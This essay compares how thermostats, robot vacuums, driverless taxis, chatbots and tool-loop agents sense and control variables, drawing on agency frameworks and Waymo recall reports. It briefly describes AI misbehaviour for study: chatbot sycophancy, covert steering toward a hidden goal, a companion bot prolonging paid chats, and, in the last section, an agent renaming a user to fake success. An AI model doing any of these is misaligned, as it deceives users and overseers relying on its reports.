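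| Causal test | How the system behaves after it has adapted to changes in the effects of its actions | None by Kenton and colleagues, who analyse other AI systems on paper |
| MEG | The possible goals, how actions affect them, and the system's policy or a record of its choices | None by MacDermott and colleagues |
| Agents and devices | A record of behaviour, and how probable each goal and each device is in advance | None by Orseau and colleagues, who use a small grid world |
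| P | How often each combination of state, action and next state occurs | Estimates from token counts for Llama 3.1 8B |

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) makes the calculation manageable by dropping the maximum. Its "effective empowerment" is the average information that an agent's actions carry into later states when the agent follows its own policy. This policy depends on the language model, the prompt, the stored memories and the written reasoning, so two agents with the same model can have different scores. The paper argues that an agent with more effective empowerment has more influence over events and earns more reward on average if rewards are spread evenly over the possible outcomes.

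Without the maximum, however, the quantity no longer measures what a system could do. A mouse that stays put has an effective empowerment of zero, whatever the floor around it. If it chooses two moves at random, it scores 3.54 bits on the open floor, slightly below its true empowerment of 3.70, because several sequences bring it back to where it started. The difference could be much larger in a safety assessment. A language model with access to a company's payment system would have a low score until it made a transfer.

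The causal test may be easier to adapt to language models, because an experimenter can tell a model in words that its actions now have different effects. MacDermott and colleagues note in their post that language models can learn some things from a prompt, so a model with fixed weights could still adapt, which a thermostat cannot do. The experimenter would have to check the model's actions, since it could describe the right change of plan and still act as before.

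## A robot vacuum cleaner and a driverless taxi

A robot vacuum cleaner and a driverless taxi each control several variables at once. No programmer can list their surroundings in full, as one could with the mouse's grid. Engineers usually handle this by stacking control loops, so that a slow loop chooses the set point for a faster one. Stacked loops are harder to count than a thermostat's single loop, and in the best-known schemes for grading such robots, someone judges the robot's level instead of counting its loops.

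### The vacuum cleaner's loops

A typical robot vacuum has a camera or laser to locate itself on a map, a bumper that registers contact, downward-facing sensors that detect stairs, and gauges for wheel rotation and battery charge. It can adjust the speeds of its two drive wheels and switch its brushes and suction on and off. It can reach any position and heading on an open floor by varying the two wheel speeds, just as a car can by varying its steering and speed.

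| Controlled variable | Set point | What the robot adjusts | Rough time to correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed | Whatever the position or clearance loop asks for | Motor voltage | Hundredths of a second |
| Clearance from a wall | A few centimetres | Difference between the wheel speeds | A second |
| Position | The next point on the cleaning path | Both wheel speeds | Seconds |
| Battery charge | Above a minimum | Whether to clean or return to the charger | An hour or more |

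If a rug slows one wheel, the wheel-speed loop raises that motor's voltage before the robot turns far off course. The position loop therefore has little left to correct and needs no information about rugs.

The battery loop switches between two states, as an on-off thermostat does. Suppose cleaning uses 1% of the charge per minute and the robot heads for its charger at 15%. On a full charge, it can clean for 85 minutes and then has at most 15 minutes to get back. If a chair blocks the way for longer than that, the battery loop fails because the position loop has failed. But a flat battery does the robot no lasting harm, so keeping the battery charged is not one of the robot's own norms in the way that finding food may be for a bacterium.

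### From a route to a steering command

A driverless taxi senses the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. It can steer, accelerate and brake. Its decisions are commonly organised into three levels: strategic (the broad goal), tactical (intermediate goals) and operational (the actions themselves).

Suppose a passenger asks for the railway station. At the strategic level, the software chooses a route that includes a right turn in 400 metres. At the tactical level, it works out that the car must first move into the right-hand lane, waits for a gap, and sets the middle of that lane as the new target. At the operational level, it calculates the steering angle needed to reach that target.

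The last step usually takes more than one loop. For example, the car might be travelling at 15 metres per second, with three metres between its axles, and start 3.5 metres to the left of its target. A position loop sets a target heading of 1.2 degrees to the right for each metre remaining, which is 4.2 degrees at first. A heading loop turns the front wheels by 0.4 degrees for each degree of heading error, or 1.7 degrees at first. A motor loop then brings the wheels to that angle and holds them there against bumps. As the car moves across, the target heading shrinks, and the car straightens before it reaches the middle of the lane.

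For small angles, if e is the distance from the middle, ψ the heading, ψ* the target heading and v the speed, then

ψ* = −(b/v)e, dψ/dt = a(ψ* − ψ), de/dt = vψ,

where a is the rate at which the heading loop removes errors and b is the corresponding rate for the position loop. Combining the three equations gives

d²e/dt² + a(de/dt) + abe = 0.

The car settles without overshooting only if a is at least 4b. Here a is 2 per second and b is about 0.31, so the heading loop is more than six times as fast as the position loop and the car doesn't weave. If an engineer doubled the response of the position loop alone, the car would cross the middle of the lane and have to come back. Stacked loops generally need to run at well-separated speeds, because the slower loop works properly only if the faster one has nearly reached its set point.

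Stacking also affects the count of variables. The lane change involves a position, a heading and a wheel angle, but the position error determines the target heading, and the heading error determines the target wheel angle. Counting all three as independent goals would overstate the taxi's breadth of control.

The lower loops can also succeed while a higher one fails. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled its cars in November 2026 because they could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A car in the wrong lane may still stay centred in it, so time on target depends on which level we measure.

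### Choosing where to sense

A list of sensors leaves out how well a robot can direct them. Tummala and Hartmann (2026), in *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition*, distinguish three forms of control over sensing:

- mechanistic control: using energy to shape the signal that reaches a sensor, by moving the sensor or by emitting a signal such as a laser pulse
- strategic control: adjusting movement, emission or attention according to what the system has sensed so far
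- agentic control: choosing how to sense, within the options and authority that the system has

A radar antenna that repeats the same sweep regardless of the echoes it receives has mechanistic control without strategic control. A driverless car has both. It prioritizes information about lane markings, nearby vehicles and pedestrians, then steers and brakes in response, which changes what it senses next.

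A robot vacuum cleaner has one laser that it can aim in any direction. It has detected a wall on its left and an open doorway on its right, but the edge between them could be in any of 64 places. Checking every boundary between neighbouring places would take 63 readings. If the robot always aims at the middle of the remaining range, each reading halves that range and it finds the edge in six. A row of 63 fixed lasers could find it at once. Being able to aim the laser therefore makes up for much of the difference in the number of sensors, but the search takes longer, so any count of what a robot senses should specify a period of time.

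Feedback-guided sensing requires more computation, and Tummala and Hartmann point out that a well-designed fixed pattern may do equally well in predictable surroundings. They also distinguish deciding how to sense from carrying out the movements. In one experiment they cite, people had to tell shapes apart by touch. They did better when they chose the movements and an experimenter moved their hand than when they moved their own hand along a path the experimenter had chosen. But in a maze that people explored by touch, they performed worse when they chose the route themselves.

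### Five dimensions of agenticness

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, by Brinnae Bent of Duke University, grades systems on "agenticness", the degree to which they have characteristics people commonly associate with agents. She avoids the word "agency", which she takes to mean a being's capacity to act intentionally and meaningfully within a social or moral framework. A high score in her scheme therefore implies nothing about intentions or moral status.

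Bent grades only systems that meet three requirements. The system must change its environment in a meaningful, lasting and measurable way. It must pursue goals through several planned steps and adapt those goals to its environment. It must also maintain a representation of the environment that persists between interactions. Bent then rates the system as threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions.

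| Dimension | Example at the threshold level | Example at the advanced level | Robot vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | A factory arm that picks parts from set locations | A household robot that cooks and cleans | Threshold |
| Goal-directed behaviour | A program that rearranges a warehouse as stock changes | A teaching system that forms abstract goals for each student | Threshold |
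| Temporal coherence | A smart home that remembers recent temperature preferences | A research system that draws on failures from months ago | Intermediate |
| Learning and adaptation | A document classifier that engineers retrain in batches | A traffic system that transfers lessons between districts | Weakest dimension |
| Autonomy | A trading program that stops when it detects a known error | A factory controller that devises responses to new failures | Intermediate |

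Bent rates the vacuum as intermediate for temporal coherence because it stores a map, its cleaning history and the location of its charger. She gives it the same rating for autonomy because it works for long periods, handles simple errors and returns to charge. She does not rate its learning but writes that it cannot improve through experience. That seems to place it below her threshold level, which requires at least some updating of parameters.

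Bent's three minimum requirements don't fit this example well. She excludes static expert systems, which apply fixed rules to a specialist subject, partly because they don't learn. But learning is not one of the requirements, and the vacuum counts as an agent without it. She also requires adaptive goals rather than fixed targets, and the vacuum's only goal is to clean. It meets this requirement only if changing its route or stopping to recharge counts as adapting its goals.

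Temporal coherence is the dimension closest to duration, but it measures memory. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, found the term only in Bent's paper, though other writers discuss memory under different names. A vacuum may keep a map for five years and still clean for only 85 minutes at a time. Still, memory makes some kinds of control possible. Another Waymo recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions, then lost sight of the officer when something blocked its view. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. To stay stopped, a car has to remember the instruction after it can no longer see the signal.

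### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) profiles four systems, including the driverless taxi, on four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5.

Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Its levels are adapted from the car industry's levels of driving automation and range from complete dependence on a human to operation without any oversight. Goal complexity ranges from having no goal, through pursuing one goal directly, to generating new goals without limit. Generality ranges from being unable to do any task to being able to do all human cognitive tasks.

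Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. A system with minor impact scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if it affects the world through people, and 3 if it acts physically. Intermediate impact raises each of these scores by one, and comprehensive impact by two. Systems that only observe score 0.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
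|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo taxi | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The taxi scores 4 for goal complexity because it handles its route, obstacles and traffic rules while balancing safety, speed and comfort. Its generality is only 2 because all its tasks are part of driving. Dung's rule for comparing profiles ranks only three of the six pairs of systems. It places the taxi above AlphaGo, and Claude with tools above AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5.

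A robot vacuum and a room thermostat with its heater both have an efficacy level of 3 because they make small, local changes to the physical world. This places them level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and above ChatGPT-3.5, which is surprising because a chatbot's advice may affect millions of people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these judgements heuristics and accept that the weight given to physical environments may need adjusting.

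They suggest empowerment as a more exact measure of impact, with cut-offs at 0.33 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. But empowerment is measured in bits, and the mouse on an open floor already had 5.93 bits. Converting it to their scale would mean dividing by a maximum, which they do not specify. A different maximum could move a robot to another level even if its abilities had not changed.

### Would two raters agree?

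Bent assigned the levels herself, based on descriptions of real and theoretical systems, and calls the exercise purely illustrative. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also assigned their levels themselves. Neither paper describes a test in which independent raters scored the same systems.

Such a test would be easy to run. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

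κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two raters grade the autonomy of 20 robots. Each rates 6 as threshold, 12 as intermediate and 2 as advanced, and they agree on 14 robots. That is 70% agreement, but with these proportions they would agree on 46% by chance (0.3² + 0.6² + 0.1²). Kappa is therefore 0.44, less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. A weighted version treats a disagreement of two levels as worse than a disagreement of one.

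Raters could easily differ on some of the published profiles. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo an efficacy of 1 because the rules of Go constrain it, but they also write that it has complete mastery within the game. A rater who treated the game as the whole environment could reasonably call AlphaGo's impact comprehensive and give it a 3.

Learning raises a similar problem for the taxi. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November 2026 to respond better to people directing traffic. A rater who counts the company's engineers as part of the system would say the system learned from the collision, while a rater looking at a single car would say somebody replaced its software. Both could be applying Bent's definitions correctly, because they draw the system's boundary in different places.

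Two raters who agree could both be wrong if they rely on the same company's description, so testing the robots themselves would help more. For a vacuum, a tester could move the charger, block a doorway or cover a sensor, then record which changes the robot handles without help. A list of the disturbances it handled would replace part of the judgement of "intermediate autonomy".

### Permission and remote help

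Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity, but their levels also describe what people do. At level 2, a person must remain engaged and ready to take control. At level 4, the system can do everything itself in certain circumstances, and people oversee it in all others. If a regulator required a safety driver in every Waymo taxi, a rater could lower the taxi's score from 4 to 2 even though its software had not changed.

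Something similar happened in November 2026, when California barred Waymo from the state's freeways (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving throughout the United States. The ban changed nothing in the cars, but permission is still indirect evidence of ability, because the regulator acted after cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. A profile should give two scores, one for what a robot can do unaided and one for what its operator or regulator allows, much as Chin and colleagues separate intrinsic from effective variety.

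To score the robot itself, we need to know how often it requires help, but no good public figure exists for driverless taxis. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says the office asked seven American companies in February 2026 how often remote staff assist their vehicles. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all refused to disclose this. Waymo claimed a material reduction in requests per mile but gave no numbers, according to TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*.

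Staffing figures give only a loose upper limit on how often the taxis receive remote help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February, or one for about every 43 vehicles, in a fleet of 3,000 driving over four million miles a week. If each request took one minute of an assistant's time, 70 people could answer at most 705,600 requests a week, or about one for every 5.7 miles. The real rate could be far lower, since assistants may spend much of their time waiting or doing other work.

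An average would also hide sudden peaks. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo's cars sent staff so many requests for confirmation before crossing junctions that replies took longer than usual.

California's disengagement figures count the times during testing when a test driver takes over or the automated system gives up control. Consumer Watchdog, an American advocacy group, calculated from the state's 2025 reports that Waymo drove 19,234 miles per disengagement, Zoox 60,682 and Nuro 646. These figures don't include requests for advice made by taxis in service, and companies may test on roads of very different difficulty.

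Remote assistants mostly affect the slower loops. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A round trip between a car and an overseas assistant therefore takes about half a second, plus the time the assistant needs to respond. In half a second, the car in the lane-change example travels 7.5 metres and its heading loop removes nearly two-thirds of an error. An assistant can usefully advise a waiting car whether to proceed, but the delay is too long for steering a car at speed.

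Companies differ in how much direct control they give remote staff. Tesla's staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the senator's office. Some Waymo staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour, but Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that they had never done so outside training.

Waymo says that its cars initiate each request for remote help and may reject the advice they receive. On that description, the remote assistant supplies information, as a camera does, and the car decides. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, so the assistant's answer influenced the car's decision. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that safety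 depends on whether the robotaxi and remote assistant are acceptable in combination.

The car alone and the car with outside advice need separate agency scores. Advice counts as outside correction only if it changes what the car would have done. A company could check this by recording what the car planned before each request for advice and what it did afterwards. Miles driven per changed plan would then estimate how long the car keeps control by itself, provided that the record also included cases in which the car should have asked for help and did not.

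## A chatbot: does it control anything?

A chatbot, much like one of Waymo's remote assistants, supplies information that somebody else acts on. It consists of a language model, which is a program that predicts how a text continues, and a page where users type messages and read replies. A plain chatbot only takes in and puts out text, but companies also connect chatbots to search engines and other tools that let them sense and change more.

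### One exchange

Suppose a user types "My bread dough is too sticky. What should I do?" The software splits the message into tokens and usually puts the company's instructions in front of it. The model then calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A 200-token reply takes 200 of these steps. The computation stops when the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

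If the user writes again, the software sends the model the whole conversation with the new message at the end. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, have not changed, so only the text connects one exchange to the next. Unless the software adds the date, the model gets the same input whether the user replies after a minute or a year.

Even a single reply involves some feedback, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. If a user asks for a rhyming couplet and the model happens to sample "rain" at the end of the first line, words such as "train" become more probable at the end of the second. A tester could change "rain" to "snow" before the model continues and check whether the second line rhymes with the new word. This is Powers's test with the rhyme as the controlled variable. It can show that the model controls a property of the text, but not that it controls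 anything outside the text.

The same feedback inflates the chatbot's empowerment. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token message can carry 1,661 bits, all of which return to the model as input. The heater with four settings had an empowerment of two bits, but the chatbot's 1,661 bits come entirely from its own words. If we count only the user's reply, and the user answers yes or no, the chatbot's empowerment for that exchange is at most one bit.

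### Who closes the loop

Fixing the sticky dough requires a control loop that extends beyond the text. Suppose the recipe calls for 500 grams of flour and 350 of water, a water-to-flour ratio of 70%, but the user has added 400 grams of water. The chatbot asks for the quantities, calculates that 400 grams of water need about 571 of flour, and recommends adding 71 grams. The user adds the flour, feels the dough and reports back.

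The controlled variable is the proportion of water in the dough, the set point is 70%, and the disturbance is the extra water. The user measures, the chatbot does a calculation, and the user adds the flour and decides whether to continue. If the user reports the recipe's 350 grams of water from memory instead of the amount in the dough, the chatbot cannot detect the mistake. Chin and colleagues divide a control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and the chatbot supplies only some of the decision-making.

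In *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, the linguist Jiří Milička (2024) denies that a language model by itself has agency in the cybernetic sense. He compares it with a thermostat, which has a very simple model of the world, in which turning on the switch warms the room, but also has its own sensor and switch. A language model is only the world model, and a human usually manages its interface with the world.

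He does accept that the characters a model simulates, such as the default assistant, can behave like agents when they interact with the world. The same model can simulate many characters with different abilities, so he takes "language models cannot do this" to mean only that nobody has yet found a simulated character that can. Tests of how well a chatbot controls something therefore give only lower bounds on its ability, as they do for a driver in a traffic jam.

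### Tomasello's feedback model

In *Agency and Intentionality* (2025), Michael Tomasello treats feedback as central to the psychology of agency. He argues that evolution cannot prepare an organism for every situation, so some organisms have evolved as feedback control systems. These organisms pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor whether their behaviour is working. emptywheel's *Free Will Agency and Evolution* (2023), a blog post on Tomasello's earlier book about the evolution of agency, compares this model to a thermostat. According to the post, Tomasello holds that no other model could enable things to control themselves.

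Tomasello applies his evolutionary work to artificial intelligence in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2025). According to the abstract, researchers who want more human-like AI could learn from the series of increasingly complex agents that led to humans. The abstract doesn't mention thermostats or language models. The contrast between the two comes from a second-hand account, the You On AI Field Guide's *Goal-Directed Agency*, which reports that Tomasello counts a thermostat as a simple goal-directed agent and a language model as stimulus-driven.

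The Field Guide presents the argument as depending on how a system is organised, not how sophisticated it is. A thermostat runs a complete control loop, whereas a language model receives a prompt and produces the kind of output that training has favoured. The model doesn't maintain a goal, act on the world to achieve it and then check the result. In an ordinary exchange, the human does the checking. The Field Guide adds that Tomasello allows for future AI systems that perceive and act in virtual environments.

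This argument fits the bread example well. But a thermostat also responds only to what reaches its sensor, so responding to a stimulus cannot be what disqualifies the chatbot. The difference is that the heater changes the thermostat's next reading without anyone's cooperation, while a reply changes the chatbot's next input only if the user writes again. The argument is therefore strongest for a single exchange. In a long conversation, each reply influences the user's next message, and the chatbot could in principle use those messages to check its progress.

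Counting thermostats as agents is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Tomasello's work. *Cooperation Requires Large Brains*, Econlib's review of the book, says that his first goal-directed agents were early vertebrates, which could set goals instead of only reacting to stimuli. A thermostat would then count as an agent while a bacterium would not, although the bacterium's feedback loop has the same parts. The review's own objection to the comparison is that a heating system has no autonomy, because a firm designs it and a consumer controls it. If that rules out the thermostat, it also rules out the chatbot, which a company trains and a user prompts.

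### A library that talks

In *Transforming Agency*, the philosophers Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) judge language models by three conditions for agency that Barandiaran helped formulate in 2009: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. They conclude that language models fail two outright and the third in part.

| Condition | Their verdict on a language model |
|---|---|
| Individuality | Fails: its own activity does not produce it or even directly affect it |
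| Normativity | Fails: it does not generate its own norms or goals |
| Interactional asymmetry | Partly fails: it does not start and sustain its interaction with the environment |

The first verdict is the clearest because a chatbot's answers, good or bad, don't change its weights. A bacterium, by contrast, uses the food it finds to rebuild itself. The company may later train a new version of the chatbot on recorded conversations, but the company does that rebuilding, not the chatbot.

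Companies withdraw chatbots that users dislike, so a chatbot's existence depends on its success through the company's decisions. Someone might raise this as an objection to the second verdict. But if the company kept paying for the computers, the chatbot would run just as well with dissatisfied users, while no such decision could keep a starving bacterium's chemistry going. The third verdict depends more on the product. A chatbot that could write first or end a conversation would do more to regulate its interaction with the user, even with the same model.

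Barandiaran and Almendros warn that calling language models mere statistical processors encourages people to overlook both their risks and their real abilities. They instead describe ChatGPT as an "interlocutor or linguistic automaton, a library-that-talks". It has no purposes, but it can carry out tasks that have a purpose built into them. For example, a letter of complaint needs a description of the fault and a request for a remedy, and a model can supply both without wanting the remedy.

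On this view, the purpose comes from the user, whose agency the chatbot changes. Barandiaran and Almendros coin the word "midtended" for cases in which the system helps to form the intention as well as carry it out. A user who asks for help with a complaint may read the draft and decide to demand compensation, which she hadn't considered before. A hammer doesn't change its user's plans in this way. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats large models as technologies that people use together, rather than mainly as agents.

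The three conditions test for autonomous agency. A thermostat fails them too, even though it keeps a room near a set temperature, so a chatbot that fails them might still be able to hold a variable near a target.

### A threshold without life, and degrees without a threshold

A threshold for agency need not require life or consciousness. The philosopher Maud van Lier and the physicist Gorka Muñoz-Gil propose one that requires neither. Agents, according to van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, are systems to which things can be "up to them". It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. Three factors always influence an agent's actions and goals:

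- its accessible history, which is what it has learned and achieved as an individual
- its adaptive repertoire, which is the set of ways in which it can interact with its environment
- its external environment

The agent's actions and goals change these factors in turn. A cat that enjoys the crash of a falling glass may push off another, and its owner then stops leaving glasses on the table. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil call behaviour like the cat's authentic because it comes from the individual animal's experience. They do not consider single-celled organisms authentic, because their responses seem to depend on their species and not on individual learning. *E. coli* therefore does not meet their threshold, but it can meet the 2009 threshold if its metabolism guides its search for food.

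Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judge that current language models also fall short. A plain chatbot has a kind of accessible history, the text of the conversation, and its replies add to that text. But the history ends with the chat, and any other copy of the model given the same text would produce the same probabilities, whereas even two cats from one litter soon differ. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think an artificial agent might come from combining a language model with stored memories and modules that can act, such as Coscientist, a system for running chemistry experiments.

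They also cite hallucination, when a model gives false or irrelevant answers, as one sign that language models are not yet agents. This is a weak sign, because people are agents and they also misremember and invent things. Such errors make a system less reliable but don't show that it lacks agency.

Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, want to drop the threshold and study separate dimensions and degrees of agency instead. They argue that philosophers have modelled agency on adult humans and so have little to offer on systems with only some of its aspects. They also criticise technologists who deny any interesting difference between people and machines. They distrust common sense on the question because companies have commercial reasons to build chatbots that fool people. They count some AI systems as social agents, which respond to social norms and can intervene in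 human relationships.

One of their examples is CarynAI, a chatbot that imitated the influencer Caryn Marjorie and charged a dollar a minute for romantic companionship. It had about 1,000 customers in May 2023, and Marjorie hoped for 20,000. Symons and Abumusab argue that even if every customer consented and the company protected their privacy, such services could damage relationships and institutions in ways that an ethics focused on individual harm would miss. To evaluate this claim, we need to know how the chatbot affects people, whether or not it meets a philosopher's definition of agency.

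Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reply that a system with some agent-like qualities still differs in kind from an agent, and that the difference affects how we should treat it. They argue that we could trust a rational and moral agent with responsibilities, but should keep fail-safes around anything less. Yet agency alone does not justify trust. In their own example, the owner moves the glasses precisely because the cat is an agent. The need for fail-safes depends on what a system can do and how reliably it does it, and both are matters of degree.

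Social agency is hard to measure as control because influence can spread without any feedback. Thousands of romantic chatbots might change how people date, but no chatbot would detect the change or correct for it. Within one conversation, however, a chatbot that charges by the minute could adjust its replies to keep the customer talking. If its designers trained it to do so, the length of the conversation would be a plausible controlled variable.

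Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, question a more basic assumption, that agency is purely a property of an individual system. The bread example partly supports them, because the user and the chatbot control the dough together. But we could not tell from a combined score how much the chatbot contributed. To find that out, we could compare how well the same cooks do with the chatbot, with a printed recipe and with no help.

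### Steering a conversation

Sometimes a chatbot acts on the user, rather than using the user as its sensor and hands. Suppose a company instructs a tutoring chatbot to bring students to the right answer without giving it away. A student solving 3x + 7 = 22 adds 7 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it, and answers 29/3. The chatbot asks her to substitute her answer into the equation. She gets 36 instead of 22, finds her mistake and answers 5. If she had subtracted correctly but forgotten to divide by 3, the chatbot could have given a different hint.

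Here the controlled variable is the student's answer, the set point is 5, and her mistakes are the disturbances. She is part of the chatbot's environment, so the chatbot doesn't need anyone else to connect it to what it controls. If she writes "just tell me", the chatbot can give an easier hint without revealing the answer. This is the best case for saying that a chatbot controls something, because it has a goal for the conversation, evidence of how far away that goal is, and different responses to different errors.

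*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, uses Dennett's approach to defend a broader claim. Treating a hammer as if it had beliefs and goals adds nothing to what we can predict from its design. Knowing a language model's chips and network layers helps little in predicting its reply, while treating the model as if it had beliefs and goals works well. In the tutoring case, "it is trying to get her to 5 without saying so" predicts the next hint better than any practical description of the weights. But, as with the mouse and the smell of cheese, a description without a goal, such as "it continues the text as a good tutor would", may predict the hint equally well.

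Pushback is a stronger test because a tester can apply this disturbance deliberately. Suppose a chatbot has correctly said that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the user insists that it is Sydney. If the chatbot gives in, it has not held its answer steady, but it may have kept the user's agreement. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Powers's test can distinguish these possibilities if the tester also tries the reverse case, in which the chatbot has said Sydney and the user rightly objects. The tester can create this case by writing the wrong answer into the conversation as the chatbot's own, since the model has no other record of what it said.

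| What the chatbot holds steady | User wrongly insists on Sydney | User rightly insists on Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Keeps Canberra | Changes to Canberra |
| Agreement with the user | Changes to Sydney | Changes to Canberra |
| Its first answer | Keeps Canberra | Keeps Sydney |

Neither case is enough by itself, because each produces the same behaviour in two of the rows. The tester should also vary the objections. A chatbot that repeats one sentence whatever the user writes resists pushback passively, as a stone wall resists cold. A chatbot that instead answers a mistaken map by explaining the map, and a false quotation by giving the correct one, varies its action with the disturbance, as a thermostat varies its heating.

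An experimenter could test whether a chatbot can steer people toward a hidden goal by secretly assigning it one of four museums and telling it to get the user to choose that one for a day out. The experimenter would pick the museum at random for each conversation, so that the chatbot could not succeed merely by praising the most popular one. A second group of users would receive messages that the chatbot had written to other people when it was assigned the same museum. These replayed messages have similar content but do not respond to what the user writes, so they are open-loop.

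Halfway through, half of the users in each group would read a bad review of the assigned museum. Suppose the review reduces the success rate of the replayed messages from 40% to 28%, a drop of 12 percentage points, and that of the live chatbot from 50% to 46%, a drop of 4. Feedback has then cancelled two-thirds of the disturbance, compared with nine-tenths for the proportional thermostat. A persuasion experiment without the replayed messages and the review could show that the chatbot influenced people, but not that it corrected for disturbances.

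*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured a related quality, how fully models use their abilities to pursue a given goal. It tested the relevant abilities separately on smaller tasks, then compared each model's result on the whole task with the result those abilities should have made possible. For example, a model that can find any one of ten facts but stops after six when asked for all ten isn't fully using its ability. Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities, and prompts meant to motivate them had only a moderate effect. This is evidence about persistence toward a stated goal, but it doesn't show how well a chatbot would hold to a goal against a user working against it.

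### How wide and for how long

A chatbot's breadth of sensing is hard to count because users can describe anything in text. In one afternoon, it may receive the weight of the flour in a user's dough, a student's answer and the terms of a lease. But it senses only what users choose to write, and their reports may be wrong. By Touchette and Lloyd's bound, only the information those reports contain about the dough counts toward controlling it.

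A chatbot's breadth of action is narrow if we count only direct effects, since it can change only the text on a screen. Through its users it can bring about almost anything a person can be talked into doing, but each effect depends on someone's consent and competence. A profile should therefore list direct and indirect effects separately. Otherwise, we would count the cook's actions as the chatbot's own when it recommended 71 grams of flour.

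The user also limits the speed of the loop. If a cook reports on the dough every half hour, the chatbot can respond to slow changes but not to a pan about to boil over. Over three hours, it gets six chances to recommend a correction. If the cook stops writing after the first report, the chatbot's control ends then, even though the conversation may stay on the company's computers for years. Corrections per conversation are therefore a better measure of duration than hours, and a tester should also record who started each correction.

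All of these scores depend on what we count as one system. The forum post *Tools, Agents, and Sycophantic Things* points out that "the chatbot" might mean the model, one running copy, or a single chat, and that by default nothing continues from one chat to the next. A single chat involves one user and perhaps a few dozen messages. The model behind it may serve millions of people for months, but its chats add up to many short control loops and no long one, because when one student finally gets to 5, no other chat receives that information.

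## A language model in a tool loop: adjusting an industrial plant

A chatbot needs a user to carry out its advice and report what happened. In a tool loop, software does both jobs by repeatedly calling a language model, carrying out the action the model chooses and returning the result to it. The software around the model, called its harness, runs the loop, stores memory and enforces permissions. With a suitable harness, a model that could only recommend adding 71 grams of flour can change the temperature of a building without needing a person in the control loop.

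### The loop step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools into one text and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. The harness makes the call, adds the output to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the same cycle in its documentation for Claude Code.

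For an agent that adjusts a plant, the loop looks like this:

```
repeat
  read      state  <- plant's instruments             (sensor)
  choose    action <- model(goal, history, state)     (comparison)
  execute   if permitted, carry out the action        (actuator)
  observe   result <- plant's instruments             (sensor)
  check     is the result inside the target band?     (comparison)
  decide    if yes, or if time has run out, stop
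            otherwise add the result to the history
```

A thermostat compares the reading with the target by subtracting one from the other. Here, the model receives both as text and produces a command, and no part of the harness has to calculate the error. Unlike a thermostat's loop, this one can also end. If the agent stops when it reaches its target, the variable is uncontrolled from then on.

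The check is the easiest step to leave out. In Codex, the loop ends when the model sends its final message, even if that message wrongly reports that the work is complete. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* cites an agent in a simulated workplace that could not find the colleague it had to contact, so it renamed another user to match. A check for the right name alone would have accepted this. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that a check must compare the observed state with the goal rather than rely on the same model's report of success.

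The harness also determines what stays in the controller's memory. Codex resends the whole conversation with every call because the model keeps nothing between calls. A single request may lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. An integral controller always keeps a running total of the error, but a tool loop has one only if something writes it into the text and the harness keeps it there.

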